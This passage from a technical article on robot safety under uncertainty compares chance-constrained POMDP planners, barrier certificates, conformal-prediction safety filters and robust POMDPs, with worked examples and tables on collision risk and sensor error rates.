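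The close match between the first and third columns is partly luck. The threshold limits the risk in each belief, not the share of runs with a collision. Also, 14 safe runs in 20 are compatible with a true share of safe runs anywhere from 46% to 88%. In another test, the robot had to navigate among many tiny obstacles in up to 20 steps. Every sampled belief had to be safe with probability 0.8, yet 18 of 50 runs included a collision. These collisions do not violate the constraint, for the same reason that the route beside the wet strip can be valid.

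In that test, the planner removed unsafe particles before each simulated step, on the grounds that a robot that is still operating cannot have crashed. Without this removal, the search deleted every action, including standing still, because unsafe particles that don't move remain unsafe. Removing them makes sense if a collision ends the run, but it gives the robot a new risk allowance at every step, so it does not replace a visit flag.

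Zhitnikov and Indelman also compared their method with a planner that enforces a limit of zero expected cost by raising a penalty during the search. That planner meets its limit only after unlimited computation. On a one-dimensional navigation problem with only 15 simulated runs per decision, it collided in 16 of 70 trials, while the new method never collided. According to the abstract, the new method also consistently finds better actions in terms of reward, but in this test the older planner earned a higher average reward (−76, against −115).

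The claim holds for a vacuum-cleaner robot that had to pass an unsafe area. The robot had no collisions with either planner in 70 trials, but with the older one it drove as far from the area as it could and never reached the exit. The older planner's search tries unsafe actions and includes them in its averages, so positions near the danger look bad even when a safe route leads past it.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024), by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the probability of failure. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, its planner applies a chance constraint with an adaptive threshold from each belief the search considers, and keeps dangerous actions out of the search. The limit therefore applies to the average risk over future readings, which the planner recomputes after each simulated history. The constraint also depends on the network's accuracy, so an action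 with a true risk of 0.12 passes a limit of 0.1 if the network estimates the risk as 0.08.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that nobody knows how large such errors are when the real world differs from the simulated training data. The objection is fair, but it also applies to a planner that samples readings from a wrong model.

### Certificates that cover every reading

Control theory offers a way to cover all readings with a single calculation instead of listing them in an infinite tree. Suppose the two-cell robot always crosses, the east cell is unsafe, and the limit on the probability of being there is 0.98. Whatever the robot's belief before a crossing, the predicted probability of being east is between 0.1 and 0.9. After a reading, it is between 0.027 and 0.973. Every belief after the first action is therefore below 0.98, on paths of any length.

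Ahmadi and colleagues generalised this idea in 2019. They look for a function $V$ of the belief that is at most 1 at the start and does not increase under any action or reading as long as it is at most 1. The robot can then never reach a belief with $V$ above 1. If all beliefs with $V\le1$ are safe, so is every path. (Their theorem requires $V$ to decrease strictly everywhere in this region. No continuous function can do that, because it has a lowest value somewhere, but the proof also works if $V$ merely does not increase.)

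A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves safety by separating the beliefs the robot can reach from the unsafe ones. A program can search for such functions among polynomials, using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. The method can check one given policy or all possible actions at once. It does not design a policy, and a failed search does not prove that the robot is unsafe, since a certificate of another form may exist.

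### A safety filter for particles

Vahs and colleagues turn the certificate into a controller for the continuous-time reach-avoid problem they set out in 2026. They argue that a tree search has to use one time step for everything, although avoiding obstacles requires quick reactions and locating the robot requires longer plans. In their architecture, a simple controller steers the average particle towards the goal, a second controller changes that command when the robot needs information, and a safety filter corrects the result.

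The filter uses the function $h_x$, which is negative inside the set to avoid. The *barrier function* $B=1/h_x$ grows without bound as the robot approaches that set from outside. For each particle that the filter protects, the control input must keep the expected rate of increase of $B$ below an amount that shrinks to zero at the boundary. Each condition is a linear inequality in the control input. Among the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities, the filter picks the one closest to the requested input, which a computer can do many times per second.

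The filter may leave out some particles. With $N$ particles and a permitted risk of $\bar\delta$ until the next measurement, it protects the safest

$$p=\big\lceil (N+1)(1-\bar\delta)\big\rceil,$$

ranked by the lowest value of $h_x$ that each has reached since the last measurement. With 1,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it protects 991 and can leave nine.

The justification is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method based on ranks. If the real robot's motion is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the particles, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so it is among the best 991 with probability at least 0.99. The method works for any shape of distribution, but it needs at least $(1-\bar\delta)/\bar\delta$ particles, or 99 for a risk of 1%.

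The particles must also be independent samples from the true belief. Resampling makes them less independent because it copies the particles that fit the reading. If only 50 distinct positions survive a precise reading, the thousand particles provide about as much evidence as 50 independent ones, too few to support a 1% risk. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for small numbers of particles and holds only in the limit, and they mention resampling methods that keep the samples independent.

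The argument also treats the real robot as one more draw of the same kind as the particles, which is not quite right, because the controller steers to keep the particles safe without seeing the real robot. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be anywhere on a circular track, one fifth of which is unsafe in scattered patches, and that it can hop by any distance. After any hop, the true risk is 20%. But a controller that tries enough distances will usually find one that lands all nine of its particles on safe patches, and the rank argument would then give a risk of at most 10%. With thousands of particles and only a few control inputs, the effect should be small.

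### From one measurement to a whole mission

The theorem covers the time until the next measurement and holds only while some control input satisfies all the inequalities. Within these limits, it applies to the current belief, regardless of the readings that led to it. A rule for acting on a warning should limit future risk, and the theorem does this for the period it covers.

To extend the guarantee to a mission with $M$ measurements, Vahs and colleagues assume that no measurement turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The left hand in the cup problem violates this assumption, but they report that they never saw such a case in their simulations or experiments. The assumption sets aside exactly the paths that make the every-path requirement strict. With it, the probability of a safe mission is at least

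$$(1-\bar\delta)^M.$$

This is a limit on an average, and it weakens quickly. A risk of 1% per interval guarantees only 61% safety over 50 measurements. To guarantee 90%, the designer must lower the risk per interval to about 0.2%, which requires at least 475 particles. (The formula printed for this conversion, $\bar\delta=1-\delta_a^{1/M}$, contains a misprint. With a permitted mission risk of $\delta_a=0.1$, it would set the risk per interval to 4.5% and guarantee only 10% safety. The correct formula is $1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$.)

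### Gathering information as a descent

A robot that does not know where it is often cannot reach the goal reliably or pass an obstacle safely. Vahs and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the radius of a ball around the average particle that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%, again using conformal prediction. Entropy, a common alternative, is useless for equally weighted particles because the usual approximation depends only on the number of particles, so it is always about 7.6 for 2,000 particles.

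The second controller uses a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a height above a valley floor. This function $W$ is positive while the uncertainty is too large and at most zero once the robot knows its position well enough. At each measurement, the controller chooses the input closest to the direct route to the goal that satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[W(b')\big]\le c\,W(b),$$

where $b'$ is the next belief and $c$ is less than 1. If this is always possible, $W$ falls to zero with probability 1. As with almost-sure reachability, this need not happen on every path. A second version of the condition limits the expected number of measurements.

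Finding such a function by hand is very hard, so Vahs and colleagues train a neural network by reinforcement learning, with a penalty at each step that grows with the uncertainty. They prove that the exact solution of this learning problem gives a valid Lyapunov function under certain conditions, but the network only approximates that solution. They tested 10,000 random beliefs in a small example with two particles. The Lyapunov condition held in 98% of the cases where it should, and every simulated robot found its position. However, the network recognised only 42% of the beliefs in which the robot had already found its position.

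### Simulated and physical robots

Vahs and colleagues ran each controller 100 times on two problems. In one, the robot moves along a line and gets its best measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In the other, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout.

| Controller | Line: success | Line: safe | Antenna: success | Antenna: safe |
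|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with a limit on average cost | 56% | 79% | 0% | 99% |
| Direct route only | 51% | 100% | 33% | 37% |
| Direct route and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Direct route and information gathering | 3% | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| All three parts | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The first row gives results for the better of two tree-search methods, using the time step that worked better on the line. With a time step ten times as long, the method reached the goal in 90% of runs instead of 66%, but was safe in only 35%. (The paper's text describes this effect backwards.) The middle rows show why the robot needs all three parts. Without the filter, it drives into the unsafe region to get a good measurement, and without information gathering, the filter leaves it stuck.

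The comparison with tree search provides less evidence about the constraints themselves. The tree-search planners used settings from an earlier paper and limited an expected cost, which Vahs and colleagues based on the distance to the unsafe set. For the new method, they trained a network for each environment. They did not test this method against Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner or *ConstrainedZero*, which also limit risk more directly.

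The robot was also much safer than the theory guarantees. In a third problem, it could find its position only by bumping into walls, with a sensor that was wrong 1% of the time. Vahs and colleagues had to permit a 10% risk per interval because the robot would not have moved otherwise. This guarantees only a 0.5% probability of a safe run over 50 measurements, but 97 of 100 runs were safe with the most cautious setting. When they let the robot postpone gathering information, its average path shortened from 7.2 to 4.2 metres, and the number of safe runs fell to 88.

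The parts can also conflict. In one run, the direct route led through the unsafe set, so the filter blocked it and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that makes the robot gather information as fast as possible if it has made no progress for a second. The rule freed the robot in this case, but they do not guarantee that it always will.

Vahs and colleagues also tested the method on a platform that floats on air bearings, as a model of a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform detects impacts with the walls and gets its speed from motion-capture cameras, with noise added. With 8,000 particles, the safety filter ran 50 times per second. In one run, the platform bumped into the upper wall, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again to confirm its position before entering the goal. The trials show that the method is fast enough for real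 hardware, but they cannot test the probabilities because Vahs and colleagues report no success rate.

### When the error rates are estimates

More particles and longer searches do not help if the model is wrong. For the Fetch robot, Wang estimated the cameras' error rates from 100 detections. If a camera missed 2 of 100 obstacles and gave 2 false alarms in 100 looks at clear cells, the 95% confidence interval for each error rate would be about 0.24% to 7%.

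Let $m$ be the rate of misses and $f$ the rate of false alarms. A cell is equally likely to contain an obstacle or not. After $j$ readings of "obstacle" and $k$ readings of "clear", the odds that it contains an obstacle are

$$\Big(\frac{1-m}{f}\Big)^{j}\Big(\frac{m}{1-f}\Big)^{k}.$$

The table gives the resulting belief in an obstacle for the estimated rates and for two alternatives within the intervals.

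| Readings | Both rates 2% | Misses 7%, false alarms 2% | Misses 7%, false alarms 0.24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one "clear" | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| one "obstacle", two "clear" | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| two "obstacle", three "clear" | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

In all three rows, the robot computes a belief of 0.02, so a limit of 0.2 allows it to drive on. Driving on is right after a single clear reading, even if the estimates are poor, but after the mixed readings in the second row, an obstacle may be more likely than not. The errors compound because each reading multiplies the odds by a wrong factor. If the true miss rate is 7% instead of 2%, the computed odds of an obstacle are 3.5 times too low after one "clear" reading and about 525 times too low after five.

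These paths are rare. With the rates in the last column, one "obstacle" reading followed by two "clear" readings occurs in about one run in 290. A limit on average risk is therefore less sensitive to the same errors. A robot that looks once and drives on only after a "clear" reading collides in 1% of runs if the miss rate is 2%, and in 3.5% if it is 7%.

This difference holds in general. Suppose that at every step the probability of any combination of next state and reading is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $h$ steps, the probability of any event is then wrong by at most $h\varepsilon$. The belief at the end of a path is a ratio, with the probability $P$ of the path's readings in the denominator, and its error can be as large as

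$$\frac{2h\varepsilon}{P}.$$

If a path has a probability of one in a thousand, an error of 0.0001 at each of ten steps is enough to make this bound useless. When a requirement applies to every path, the model therefore has to be most accurate on improbable paths, for which the designer has the least data.

The calculation assumes that repeated looks fail independently, but the error rates do not show whether they do. If the camera misses a glass door because of the lighting, it will probably miss the door again from the same position. With error rates of 2%, the calculation lowers the belief in an obstacle to 0.0004 after two "clear" readings, but if the second look always repeats the first, the correct belief is still 0.02. A test with 100 separate objects would not reveal this dependence.

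### Planning for a set of models

A *robust POMDP* replaces uncertain probabilities with sets of possible values, and a robust policy must meet its requirement for every model these sets allow. For the camera, the set could contain all error rates from 0.24% to 7%. The robot then has a range of beliefs after each path, and the highest one must be below the limit.

After one "obstacle" and two "clear" readings, the highest belief is 0.66, so the robot has to look again. A third "clear" reading lowers it to 0.12, and the robot can drive on. These values assume that the unknown rates stay the same. If the rates can change from one reading to the next, the highest beliefs are 0.70 and 0.15.

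More test data can replace the extra look. With 20 errors in 1,000 tests for each rate, each interval shrinks to about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the highest belief after the first three readings is 0.07. The robust guarantee still depends on the tests having been representative, and both intervals contain the true error rates only about 90% of the time.

If the camera gives no false alarms in 100 tests, the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. In the model where this rate is zero, one "obstacle" reading proves that there is an obstacle, and no number of "clear" readings can change that. A robust requirement on every path would therefore close the cell to the robot permanently after a single alarm. To avoid this, the designer has to assume a lower bound above zero, and the result depends heavily on that bound.

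The designer can instead treat the unknown error rates as part of the hidden state. The robot then updates its belief about the rates and the obstacle together. If all rates were equally plausible before the 100 tests, the belief in an obstacle is 0.04 after one "obstacle" and two "clear" readings, and 0.05 after two "obstacle" and three "clear" readings. These values are about twice the original 0.02 but far below the worst cases of 0.66 and 0.98, because the models that produce those are possible but unlikely. The every-path requirement then applies to an average over models, so it no longer protects the robot if its camera is one of the bad ones.
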